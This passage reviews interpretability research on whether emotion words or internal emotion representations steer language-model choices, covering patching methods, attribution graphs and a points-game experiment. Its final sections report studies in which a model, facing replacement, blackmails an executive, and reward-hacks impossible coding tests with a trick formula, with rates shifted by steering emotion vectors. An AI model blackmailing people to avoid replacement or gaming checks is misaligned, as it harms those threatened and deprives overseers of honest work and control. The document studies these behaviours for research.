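Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the size and source of these errors. With $\delta = a' - a$, they split the error into two parts:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi$$

The matrix $H$ (the Hessian) describes how the gradient changes, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the size of $\delta$. $H$ measures the curvature of the whole network after the patched site. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse.

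Their correction adds the term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass and doesn't require computing the full matrix. A smooth version of the invented example shows why it works. Suppose the signal adds $e - e^2/4$ to the margin. As before, its contribution rises from 0 to 1 as $e$ goes from 0 to 2, and the first-order estimates are 2 and 0. The second derivative is −0.5 everywhere, so the correction is $\frac{1}{2} \times 4 \times (-0.5) = -1$. The corrected estimates are 1 from the neutral run and −1 from the pain run, both exact. In the original example, the second derivative is zero on either side of the sharp bend, so the correction would add nothing. Zhang and Wang's guarantees assume a smooth curve, which is reasonable for most transformer components, but a smooth curve can still bend abruptly.

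For large changes, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. The table shows some of their results, given as the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one with John and Mary, and in the fact task the model completes factual statements.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
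|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

The correction works well for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On facts, most of the error remains even with five steps, and integrated gradients do no better, though in theory they should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. In Pythia-410M, their error on names was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, so some of the measured error seems to have a source other than curvature. The fact prompts also differed from the prompts they were paired with by a random token, which is a rougher change than replacing "pain" with "paper". Even so, the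 error was 57% in the base version of the model used in the points game, which is a good reason to check any estimate for that model by exact patching.

In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who looked only at the top 20 would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

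Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. This flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off. That seems acceptable for their purpose, which is deciding where to use more computation.

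Exact measurements at a few sites can also improve the estimates elsewhere. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors at many sites have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of sites from every part of the ranking and adds the median error to the estimates for unchecked sites. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the top-ranked sites. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error for neurons by 17% to 26% compared with checking only the top-ranked ones.

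A shared error matters most if the influence of an emotion word is spread over many components. Gemma-2-9B has about 600,000 neurons, so a shared error of 0.00001 logits per neuron at one token position would add up to 6 logits, far more than the margin of 1.25 in the points game. A sum of small estimates is therefore poor evidence for a spread-out influence. Zhang and colleagues add that even if the estimated effect of each site is accurate, patching those sites together may not reproduce the behaviour.

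### Testing a route with path patching

Patching a site changes everything after it, so the result does not show which route the influence took. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens that effect. If A responds to "pain" and B is an emotion representation, ordinary patching does not show whether B carries the influence or only adjusts it.

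Path patching tests the connection between a sender and a receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced the name task in GPT-2 small, used a version that can be applied to the points game. The researcher first saves the activations from the pain prompt and the neutral prompt. She then runs the neutral prompt with the sender set to its pain value and all other heads held at their neutral values, and records the receiver's resulting input. Finally, she runs the neutral prompt again, replaces only the receiver's input with the recorded one, lets everything after the receiver update, and measures the margin. Holding the other heads fixed removes any route to the receiver that passes through them.

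The altered input can be the receiver's query, key or value. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, while values determine what it copies. The researcher can therefore learn whether the word "pain" changes which part of the prompt the head attends to from the final position, or what it copies from there.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Writing out the computation in full gives four places where the input enters:

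$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Normally all four copies of $x$ are identical. To measure only the influence that passes through both layers, a researcher can give $x_3$ the emotional input and keep the other three neutral.

Researchers can also use this to score a whole explanation. They list the routes that are supposed to matter, feed unrelated text into all the others, and check how much the output changes. An explanation scores 100% if the output stays the same on every example, and 0% if the explanation does as badly as a baseline in which none of the routes under study matter.

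Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to a well-known account of how models repeat earlier text, such as completing a second "N" with "athan" after "Nathan" has appeared. In this account, an early head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head finds a token whose predecessor matches the current one and copies it. In a small two-layer model, restricting the later heads to the inputs described in this account explained only 28.2% of their effect. Letting them also use what other early heads had computed from the same tokens raised this to 48.6%. The two-step account was right about the main parts but left out more than half of what the heads did. The claim that a word activates an emotion vector, which then changes the choice, is a similar two-step account and could be incomplete in the same way.

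### Attribution graphs

Path patching needs a proposed route to test. An attribution graph can suggest one, by showing how internal features on a particular prompt contribute to each other and to the output. Building one starts with a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

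Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the stream, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers hope that single features are easier to interpret than single neurons. In a prompt about pain, one feature might respond to bodily injury and another to penalties in games.

The imitation is imperfect, so the graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) include an error term for each transcoder, equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the reconstruction. The method then fixes the attention weights at the values they had on this prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the normalisation factors as fixed too. What remains is linear around that prompt, so the influence of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is a simple product:

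$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a feature has an activation $a_s$ of 3 and its direct connections to the target have a total weight $w_{s \to t}$ of 0.2, it contributes 0.6 to the target. The sources are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error terms, and the final targets are output logits. The margin is a difference of two logits, so a researcher could also use it as the target.

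Each simplification hides some of the influence. An error term has no incoming edges, so any influence that passes through it appears to start there. If the transcoders reconstruct the emotional part of an activation badly, the path traced back from the choice may end at an error term before it reaches "pain". Because attention is held fixed, a graph can show what a head copied from the word "pain", but not why the head attended to that word instead of to the points. If emotional wording works mainly by attracting attention, the graph will omit the most important step.

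Researchers usually remove weak edges from an attribution graph to keep it readable, which makes the influence look more concentrated than it is. If a graph shows three strong features but a thousand edges were deleted, the influence could still be spread over many components. The graph also breaks down the output on one prompt, not the difference between two prompts, so many of its features may be involved in producing any digit. Comparing it with a graph for the neutral twin would help separate those features from the ones that contribute to the difference.

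Someone also has to decide what the features mean and group similar ones together. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this slow work for 15 graphs, using examples of text that activate each feature. Its grouping ignores where the features are in the model and how they influence each other. Examples alone may also be ambiguous, since a feature labelled "suffering" might respond to the concept or only to a few words.

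A graph is thus a hypothesis about the original model, and testing it requires intervention. Researchers remove the features that the graph marks as important and check whether the target changes as predicted. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) applied this test in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, both to graphs that ended at the next token, as usual, and to graphs that ended at the reading of a probe for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness.

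For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing features found only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's average reading from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the output tokens. Removing features found only in the output graph changed every token but left the reading at 101.8. The separation is incomplete, because removing the features that both graphs shared lowered the reading even further and changed 38% of the tokens. Still, a graph of how a model comes to represent an emotion may show little about how it chooses, so a study of decisions should use the margin as its target.

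Of these, the sentiment graphs are the most similar to graphs of emotional prompts, though they came from film reviews and involved no decision. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detected that the text was a review. Another responded to positive superlatives, including those in proper names. A third responded to expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, and was more active on negative reviews but also active on positive ones. Palit and colleagues suspect that the graphs recovered only part of the sentiment direction, because judging a review often depends on a whole sentence. Emotional prompts that never name the emotion may pose the same difficulty.

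### A combined procedure

The steps below combine these methods into one test of whether an emotion signal affects a choice, using the points game as an example. This combination is not a published standard, and the numbers of sites are only suggestions.

1. Write matched prompts. The pain prompt needs several neutral twins with the same number of tokens, and a version that attaches the pain to option 2 instead of option 3. Set some wordings aside before looking at any activations, so that they can serve as a fair test at the end.

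2. Measure the total effect against each twin. If it is no larger than the differences among the neutral twins themselves, there is no reliable effect to trace.

3. Scan the model. The residual stream has only about 3,800 sites in a 42-layer model on a 90-token prompt, so exact patching is affordable there. It is also advisable, since in Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M the median error of attribution patching was 45% for the residual stream and 4% for heads. Use attribution patching for heads and neurons, starting once from the pain run and once from the neutral run, and rank each site by the larger of its two estimates. A saturated signal can then still show up from the other side.

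4. Patch the top 200 sites exactly, along with 300 chosen at random from the rest. If none of the 300 has an effect above some threshold, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of the unchecked sites do. That could still be 600 of 60,000 head activations, and many smaller effects could add up, so patch large random groups of the low-ranked sites together as well. Kramár and colleagues use such groups to set an upper limit on what a scan has missed. If no single site matters much but the groups move the margin considerably, the influence is probably spread out, or some sites are acting as backups for others.

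5. Test the route from word to mediator to decision. Suppose the exact patches point to an emotion direction at the full stop after "pain". Path patching from the word to this position should raise the projection onto the direction, and path patching from there to the final position should move the margin. Then put the pain run's projection into the neutral run, without changing anything else, to see how much of the total effect it produces by itself.

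6. Block the mediator while the word stays. Run the pain prompt with the projection set to its average neutral value at every layer and position where the signal appears. Make changes of equal size along random directions for comparison, and check that the model can still play the game when there is no penalty. If the margin barely moves, the mediator found in step 5 may still matter, because the word may have a backup route.

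7. Repeat the interventions on the wordings set aside in step 1, using the same direction, layers and positions in the sentence. Include prompts that imply pain without naming it, and prompts that contain the word without the feeling, such as "pain au chocolat". A direction that works only when the word "pain" appears could be a response to familiar wording. If it also works for "your hand will be crushed" and does nothing for the pastry, an abstract representation becomes more plausible.

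## The view that emotion words act as learned cues

When a model gives up a point because the prompt mentions pain, the simplest explanation is that it is continuing a pattern from its training text, where people usually avoid whatever comes with the word "pain". It would do this much as it writes "Prize" after "Nobel Peace", without needing to represent how bad the pain is or anything pain has in common with grief or humiliation.

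The rest of the prompt can add to an emotion word's effect as a cue. In the points game, the pain clause follows the goal of getting the most points and begins with "However". A model trained to follow instructions may take this as a hint that the user wants an exception to the goal. Safety training also teaches models to avoid encouraging harm, so a prompt about pain may trigger a cautious response that has little to do with the game.

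The cue view holds that the influence of emotion words depends on their particular wording, and does not pass through an internal variable that other descriptions of the same feeling would also change. In terms of mediation analysis, nearly all of the effect would be direct rather than carried by an emotion signal. Rival views can also treat the influence as learned, since an emotion vector would be a product of training too.

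Researchers mostly describe this view in order to test it. Bianco and Shiller, for example, list heuristics tied to the words "pain" and "pleasure", instruction-following habits, and socially learned scripts as possible explanations of the game results. They also list internal valence variables, and do not commit to any of these explanations.

### What nine models did in the points game

Keeling and colleagues described the intensity of the pain either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second version, choosing 2 brought pleasure instead, with a similar pair of scales. They ran every prompt 50 times on each of nine models, and counted a trade-off when most answers switched away from 3 once the intensity passed some level. Four models made at least one:

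| Model | Pain, number | Pain, words | Pleasure, number | Pleasure, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4o | yes | no | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o mini | no | no | no | yes |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided option 3 at every intensity of pain and almost never gave up a point for pleasure. Llama 3.1-405b responded to pain when the prompt expressed it in numbers but kept choosing option 3 when the prompt described it in words.

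Some of the odder results look like reactions to particular words. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in fewer than one in ten with "excruciating" pain. It also refused in all 50 runs with "extremely intense" pleasure, but in only 17 of 50 with "exhilarating" pleasure. One refusal mentioned addictive substances, which seem to appear more often with "intense pleasure" than with "exhilarating pleasure" in ordinary writing. If the models were responding to an amount of feeling, the top of each scale should have had the largest effect.

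Keeling and colleagues suggest that the models failed to register the intended differences between the scale words. That could also happen in a model that has a general concept of pain but misjudges one adjective. Their conclusion goes against a pure cue view, since they take the graded responses as evidence that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate. They leave open whether those representations motivate the model itself or only help it imitate people. They also suspect that safety training explains why some models avoided pain at every intensity, and that it may hide a graded representation in those models. They conclude that the models are priorities for investigation but not yet candidates for sentience.

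The control prompt left out the whole pain clause, including "However", so comparing against it cannot show that the word "pain" was responsible. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) similarly object in *The Pain Axis* that behavioural tests often lack matched controls that involve no feeling.

### Gemma's answers

Bianco and Shiller ran the same game on Gemma-2-9B-it before they examined the model's internals. The table combines all intensities and leaves out the six answers that did not give one clear digit.

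| Prompt | Valid answers | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feeling mentioned | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain, number | 498 | 4 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain, words | 399 | 4 | 393 | 2 |
| Pleasure, number | 497 | 7 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure, words | 400 | 2 | 1 | 397 |

When the pain was given as a number, Gemma never chose 3 in a valid answer, so it avoided a pain of 1 out of 10 as reliably as a pain of 10. This is consistent with Gemma responding to the presence of the word "pain" regardless of the number next to it.

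The pleasure results are more striking. Bianco and Shiller ran each intensity 50 times, and the model gave a clear 2 in all but 14 of the 500 runs with numerical ratings. Even if all 14 had a rating of 1, the model gave up a point for the mildest pleasure on the scale in 36 of 50 runs. With verbal labels, it chose 2 in only one of 400 runs, so it gave up a point for "exhilarating" pleasure at most once in 50 runs. It is hard to see how a model that weighs an amount of pleasure against a point could produce this pattern.

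On the cue view, Gemma may have responded to the description of the scale in the numerical prompts rather than to the rating. Those prompts all describe the ends of the scale, so they contain a phrase like "the worst pain imaginable", or its pleasant equivalent, whatever the rating. The verbal prompts contain no such phrase. Researchers could test this explanation by deleting the description.

### Why this is not proof

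A sensible player might also respond the same way to every intensity of pain. Option 3 is worth only one point more than option 2, and someone who cares about pain in proportion to its intensity might still give up one point to avoid the slightest pain. A better test would raise the value of option 3 until the model accepts the pain, and check whether the number of points needed increases with the pain's intensity rating.

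Counting the digits the model chose can also hide a graded effect. If raising the pain intensity from 1 to 10 increased the logit margin for 2 from 5 to 8, the model would still choose 2 nearly every time at both levels. Bianco and Shiller's probes could decode the intensity from Gemma's activations, but this shows only that the information was present.

Dependence on format is stronger evidence, but it has other explanations too. Gemma might have a general representation of pleasure that the verbal labels don't activate, or activate too weakly to outweigh the instruction to get the most points. Keeling and colleagues argue that models may have separate "pockets of representation", so they do not treat inconsistent trade-offs as a sign that nuanced representations are missing.

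A graded response would not refute the cue view, because a model could learn a separate response to each number or adjective. Each has its own associations, and "pain ranked 9" probably appears near mentions of hospitals and strong drugs more often than "pain ranked 2" does.

A rating of zero is more informative because the prompt still contains the keyword but there is no consequence. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, included this control in a version of the game that replaced pain and pleasure with consequences such as deletion, shutdown and free time. They tested eight models with ratings from 0 to 10. Their fitted curves for GPT-4o imply that it chose 3 only about 10% of the time when option 2 came with free time rated 0, which the prompt defined as none at all. It chose 3 about as rarely when the consequence was shutdown rated 0. GPT-4o usually gave up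 a point with nothing to gain or avoid, apparently because the prompt mentioned the topic.

Not every model did this. When option 3 carried a risk of deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 chose it at a rating of 0 and avoided it equally at every rating from 1 upwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the same risk up to a rating of 4. Free time and deletion are not feelings, so these results are better evidence about keywords in the game than about emotion words. But they suggest that the cue view could be right about one model and wrong about another.

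### Phrases such as "this is very important to my career"

The cue view also covers incidental emotion, meaning emotion unrelated to the options. The best-known example is EmotionPrompt, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested on six models in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They added one of 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", to the end of a prompt and reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another. They took these improvements as a sign of emotional intelligence.

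Their averages are much less impressive. On the first set, without worked examples in the prompt, mean accuracy was 51.65% with the original prompts and 51.98% averaged over the 11 sentences. It reached 55.24% only when Li and colleagues picked the best-scoring sentences afterwards, which would raise the score somewhat even if the sentences had no effect. GPT-4's average accuracy fell slightly, from 80.75% to 78.96%. Some of the sentences also told the model to recheck its answer, which is more an instruction than an expression of emotion.

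Later tests mostly found weak and inconsistent effects. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put short expressions of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed little, and strengthening "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference. The effects varied most on questions about social situations. Choosing an emotion separately for each question gave more consistent gains than using one emotion throughout, so the wording did have some effect. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that politeness sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Patel and Liang (2026), however, reported in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that positive phrases made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic.

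A comparison by Zhao and colleagues fits the cue view fairly well. Adding an emotional sentence to school mathematics problems changed the accuracy of four models by less than 2 percentage points. Paraphrasing the problems as well lowered it by 1 to 8 points. Wording seems to have mattered more than emotion, although some of the paraphrases may have made the problems harder or less clear. The small effects of emotion do not favour the cue view in particular, because a model could represent the user's fear very well and still not need that representation to solve a mathematics problem.

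### How strongly a familiar word can pull

The cue view requires a word's usual associations to influence the output even when the context makes them irrelevant. Wang (2026) measured this in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* with prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning. In one prompt, "doctor" is defined to mean "forest", and the model has to give a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but "doctor" is usually associated with "hospital". A control prompt gives the same new meaning to a word with weaker associations, such as "class".

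In a small Gemma model, the log-probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital" was about 16.6 with the control words and 8.0 with "doctor". The right answer, "forest", was more probable in both cases, so the model's answers alone would not have revealed the pull. The average effect was in the same direction in all 11 models Wang tested. The smallest, 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B-it, still cuts the odds of the right answer by a factor of 3.7. For every type of item except words redefined as their opposites, the pull was stronger when the model's ordinary preference for the familiar associate was stronger.

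This supports the mechanism in general, but the study did not examine emotional choices. It also leaves open whether the word "doctor" leads to "hospital" directly or through a concept of doctors, and the same question applies to "pain". Tagliabue and colleagues found an internal pain direction in 25 models that responded less to injuries described as painless than to painful ones, which is some evidence against the purest version of the cue view.

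### What the view predicts

If emotion words act as learned cues, the effect should depend on whether the word appears, regardless of what the prompt describes. "A moment of pain rated 0" should still make the model less likely to choose option 3. If the prompt never names the feeling, an option that crushes the player's hand in a door should deter the model no more than one that involves a piece of paper.

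Synonyms complicate this. "Agony" appears in many of the same contexts as "pain", and "crushed hand" may also be a familiar warning, so a model could have learned a cue for each. A defender could explain almost any result by adding more cues, but a large enough collection of cues would amount to a concept. The view is easier to test if its defenders specify what determines the size of the effect. If it is how strongly a phrase is associated with avoidance, a common phrase for a slight pain should move the margin more than an unusual description of a terrible one. Following Wang's approach, researchers could measure this association for each phrase in a separate prompt and check whether it predicts the shift in the game better than severity does.

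Bianco and Shiller propose several such tests, using paraphrases, synonyms and new symbols that stand for pain or pleasure. For example, the prompt could define an invented word, "dax", as what a person feels when a door shuts on their hand, and then say that choosing option 3 causes a dax. The definition must avoid the word "pain", or the old cue would still be in the prompt. If the cue view is right, "dax" should have no effect, at least in a model whose training data never used the word this way. "Pain" should also keep some of its influence even after the prompt redefines it as a kind of paper.

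This view also makes specific predictions about the model's internals. The attention heads that carry the influence should read from the position of "pain", or from later positions that hold a copy of the word, and should contribute little when the prompt only implies the feeling. A direction found with numerical prompts should work poorly on verbal ones. If the word stays in the prompt, setting an emotion vector to its neutral value should leave most of the shift in place. Inserting that vector's emotional value into the neutral run should produce almost no shift. Replacing the word with an unfamiliar description of the same pain should return the margin to that of the neutral twin, no matter how clearly the description conveys that option 3 will hurt.

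## The view that abstract emotion representations drive decisions

The representation view holds that language models can represent an emotion concept with an internal variable. Many different descriptions of a feeling would change this variable, and later computations would use it to choose between options. Similarly, a person will avoid an option that means having a hand crushed in a door, whether or not anyone uses the word "pain". If the view is right, most of the effect of emotional wording is indirect in the sense used in mediation analysis, meaning that it passes through the variable. Setting the variable to its neutral value should then remove most of the effect.

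The most detailed case for this view comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that keeping track of a character's feelings helps a model predict human-written text during pretraining, because a desperate person makes different choices from a calm one. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to write the part of an assistant. They treat the assistant as one more character, for which the model reuses the emotion concepts it learned from fiction, news and forums. If they are right, a model that represents the assistant as desperate should make it behave roughly as desperate people do in text.

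### From stories to vectors

To find the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories, each about a character who feels one of these emotions. The model wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so one story about desperation describes a bounced rent check and a trip to a pawn shop.

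They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream. For each story $s$, with $T_s$ tokens, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the results over the set $S_e$ of stories about emotion $e$:

$$u_e = \frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{s \in S_e} \frac{1}{T_s - 49}\sum_{t=50}^{T_s} h_{s,t}$$

Subtracting the mean over all the emotions gives $d_e = u_e - \bar{u}$. A last step removes differences that have little to do with emotion. They ran the model on neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough components $p_1, \dots, p_K$ to explain half of the variance, and removed the part of each vector that lies along them:

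$$v_e = d_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (d_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

If the stories about anger had shorter sentences, this step would probably remove much of that difference, because sentence length also varies in neutral text. It would not remove something that appears only in the emotional stories, such as frequent mentions of trembling hands. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings hold without this step, and they accept that the vectors probably still reflect some quirks of the stories.

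The vectors seem to match the emotions they are named after. Multiplying the "desperate" vector by the model's output matrix raises the logits of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The direction along which the 171 vectors differ most accounts for 26% of their variance and correlates with human ratings of valence at r = 0.81, over the 45 emotions that had such ratings. The next direction accounts for 15% and correlates with arousal at r = 0.66.

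However, a much simpler system can pass some of these checks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) replaced the language model with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. It averaged these vectors over the words of stories that another replication had generated with the same prompt. On topics not used to build the directions, the averages identified the right emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Directions built from the emotion words alone, without any stories, identified it in 28% to 33%. Banning the word "desperate" from a story leaves in the words that usually appear near it, such as those about arrest, unemployment and divorce.

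Sofroniew and colleagues expected something like this and do not find the arrangement by valence and arousal surprising. But it means that reading an emotion from the stories is weak evidence for an abstract concept. The pain direction found by Tagliabue and colleagues calls for the same caution. It responded less to injuries described as painless, but *World Properties without World Models* found that static word vectors do too, so the result is now weak evidence against the cue view. Averaged word vectors could not explain why the "afraid" vector becomes more active when only the dose of a painkiller in the prompt changes from safe to dangerous, and they have no bearing on steering.

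The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current phrase, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story, and do not measure a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. It distinguished 15 emotions with 39% to 83% accuracy, depending on the type of scenario, compared with 6.7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers did not take the results as evidence of a persistent emotional state. Such a state might be unnecessary, since the model can use attention to retrieve an earlier emotion when it becomes relevant.

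### Preferences between activities

To test whether the vectors influence choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities in eight categories, including helpful, neutral, aversive and unsafe ones. They paired every activity with every other in both orders, giving 4,032 pairs. Each prompt asked whether the model would prefer (A) one activity or (B) the other, and started the answer with an opening bracket so that the letter came next. The letter with the higher logit counted as the model's choice, regardless of the margin.

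They converted the wins into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On the standard scale, an activity with score $R_A$ beats one with score $R_B$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

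In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activities' Elo scores at r = 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at r = −0.74.

A good part of this correlation comes from harmful activities, which have low scores and tend to activate "hostile". Without the 16 activities in the misaligned and unsafe categories, the values in the paper's appendix give correlations of only about 0.49 and −0.50. The remaining activities include clear exceptions, such as admitting uncertainty, which had the highest score, 2,885, but a "blissful" activation of just 0.004, and working on something boring, which had a higher activation, 0.023, but a score of 1,159.

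Even a perfect correlation could mean only that the model recognises which activities sound pleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore split the activities into two groups of 32 and added an emotion vector to the model's residual stream at the words of one group. They did this at several middle layers with a strength of 0.5, meaning half the average length of the residual stream vectors there. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Against an unsteered activity with the same original score, a steered activity's chance of being chosen would rise from 50% to 77% with "blissful" and fall to 15% with "hostile".

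They repeated the test with 35 vectors, some positively and some negatively correlated with preference. The more strongly a vector's activation had correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed the scores in the same direction (r = 0.85). This is better evidence than the two examples, because a change that only disrupted the prompt would probably not match the earlier correlations so closely. However, the steering strength was five times the maximum in the tests of blackmail and reward hacking, and steering this hard can also distort how the model describes the activity.

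The appendix compares the effects of "blissful" and "hostile" across layers. The activations predicted preference about equally well at every depth, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers may detect the emotion in the words of each option and attend to the more positive one. Steering in later layers would then have little effect because the heads would already have moved the information to the position where the model answers. Path patching could test this explanation.

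### Blackmail and cheating on tests

The other main experiments test longer behaviour, in which the model reasons before acting. In the blackmail test, it plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the company is about to replace Alex with another AI system, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair.

The other test concerns reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks by exploiting their flaws instead of doing the task. The model receives coding problems whose requirements no legitimate solution can meet. One asks for a function that sums a list of numbers faster than Python can. The numbers in each test list happen to be evenly spaced, so a formula that works only for such lists will pass.

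In both tests, the "desperate" vector became more active at moments when desperation would be plausible. Its activation was high when Alex considered that only seven minutes remained before new restrictions. On the coding problem, it rose after failed attempts and fell when the trick worked. Sofroniew and colleagues also ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each, and found that blackmail was more common in versions with more "desperate" and less "calm" activation.

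They then steered the model during the tests. The table shows the results for one blackmail scenario and for the list problem, with vectors added or subtracted at 5% of the average length of the residual stream.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |

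The paper reports the 22% for this one scenario, but Sofroniew and colleagues attribute it to a suite of scenarios in their summary for general readers. If each blackmail figure comes from 50 runs, as in the comparison of prompts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 13% to 35% without steering and 58% to 83% with "desperate" added. In that case, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

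Across seven problems, the average rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength of "calm" increased over the same range. The starting rates differed between problems, but most showed the same pattern.

The blackmail results come from an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues could not use the final version because it too often recognises that it is being evaluated and never blackmails anyone in this scenario. The figures therefore show how the vectors affected a related model, and are weak evidence of how likely the released model is to blackmail a user.

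On the cue view, steering could affect the coding results by making the model write that it is desperate. The model reads its own reasoning as it writes, so those words could then lead to the behaviour that usually follows them in stories. Something like this may have happened when "calm" was subtracted, since the reasoning filled with capital letters and talk of cheating. But the printed transcript for the list problem, when "desperate" was added, contains no obvious emotion. The model notes that its function is too slow, examines the tests, spots the pattern and writes the formula.

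At least some of the influence therefore seems to work without emotional wording in the output. The evidence is a few transcripts that readers judged to be free of emotion, and these could still contain subtler signs of urgency. Researchers could test this by giving the steered model's reasoning to an unsteered model and checking whether it cheats as often from that point as the steered model does.

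### Specific emotions or just valence

A vector for "desperate" also has a negative valence, so its effect could come from unpleasantness in general rather than desperation. Valence may explain most of the results of the preference experiment. The more positive an emotion was, the more strongly its vector's activation tended to correlate with preference (r = 0.76). Claude rated the emotions' valence, but its ratings agreed closely with human ratings for the 45 emotions that had both (r = 0.92).

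The blackmail results do not fit this explanation. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, although they have opposite valence. "Sad" and "desperate" had opposite effects, although both are negative. Something more specific than valence must have caused these effects, though it might be a property, such as urgency, that "desperate" shares with other concepts.

As the strength of anger increased, blackmail peaked at about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model sometimes emailed the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. The recorded rate of blackmail can therefore fall while the model's behaviour gets worse. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then reasoned confidently and expressed few moral reservations.

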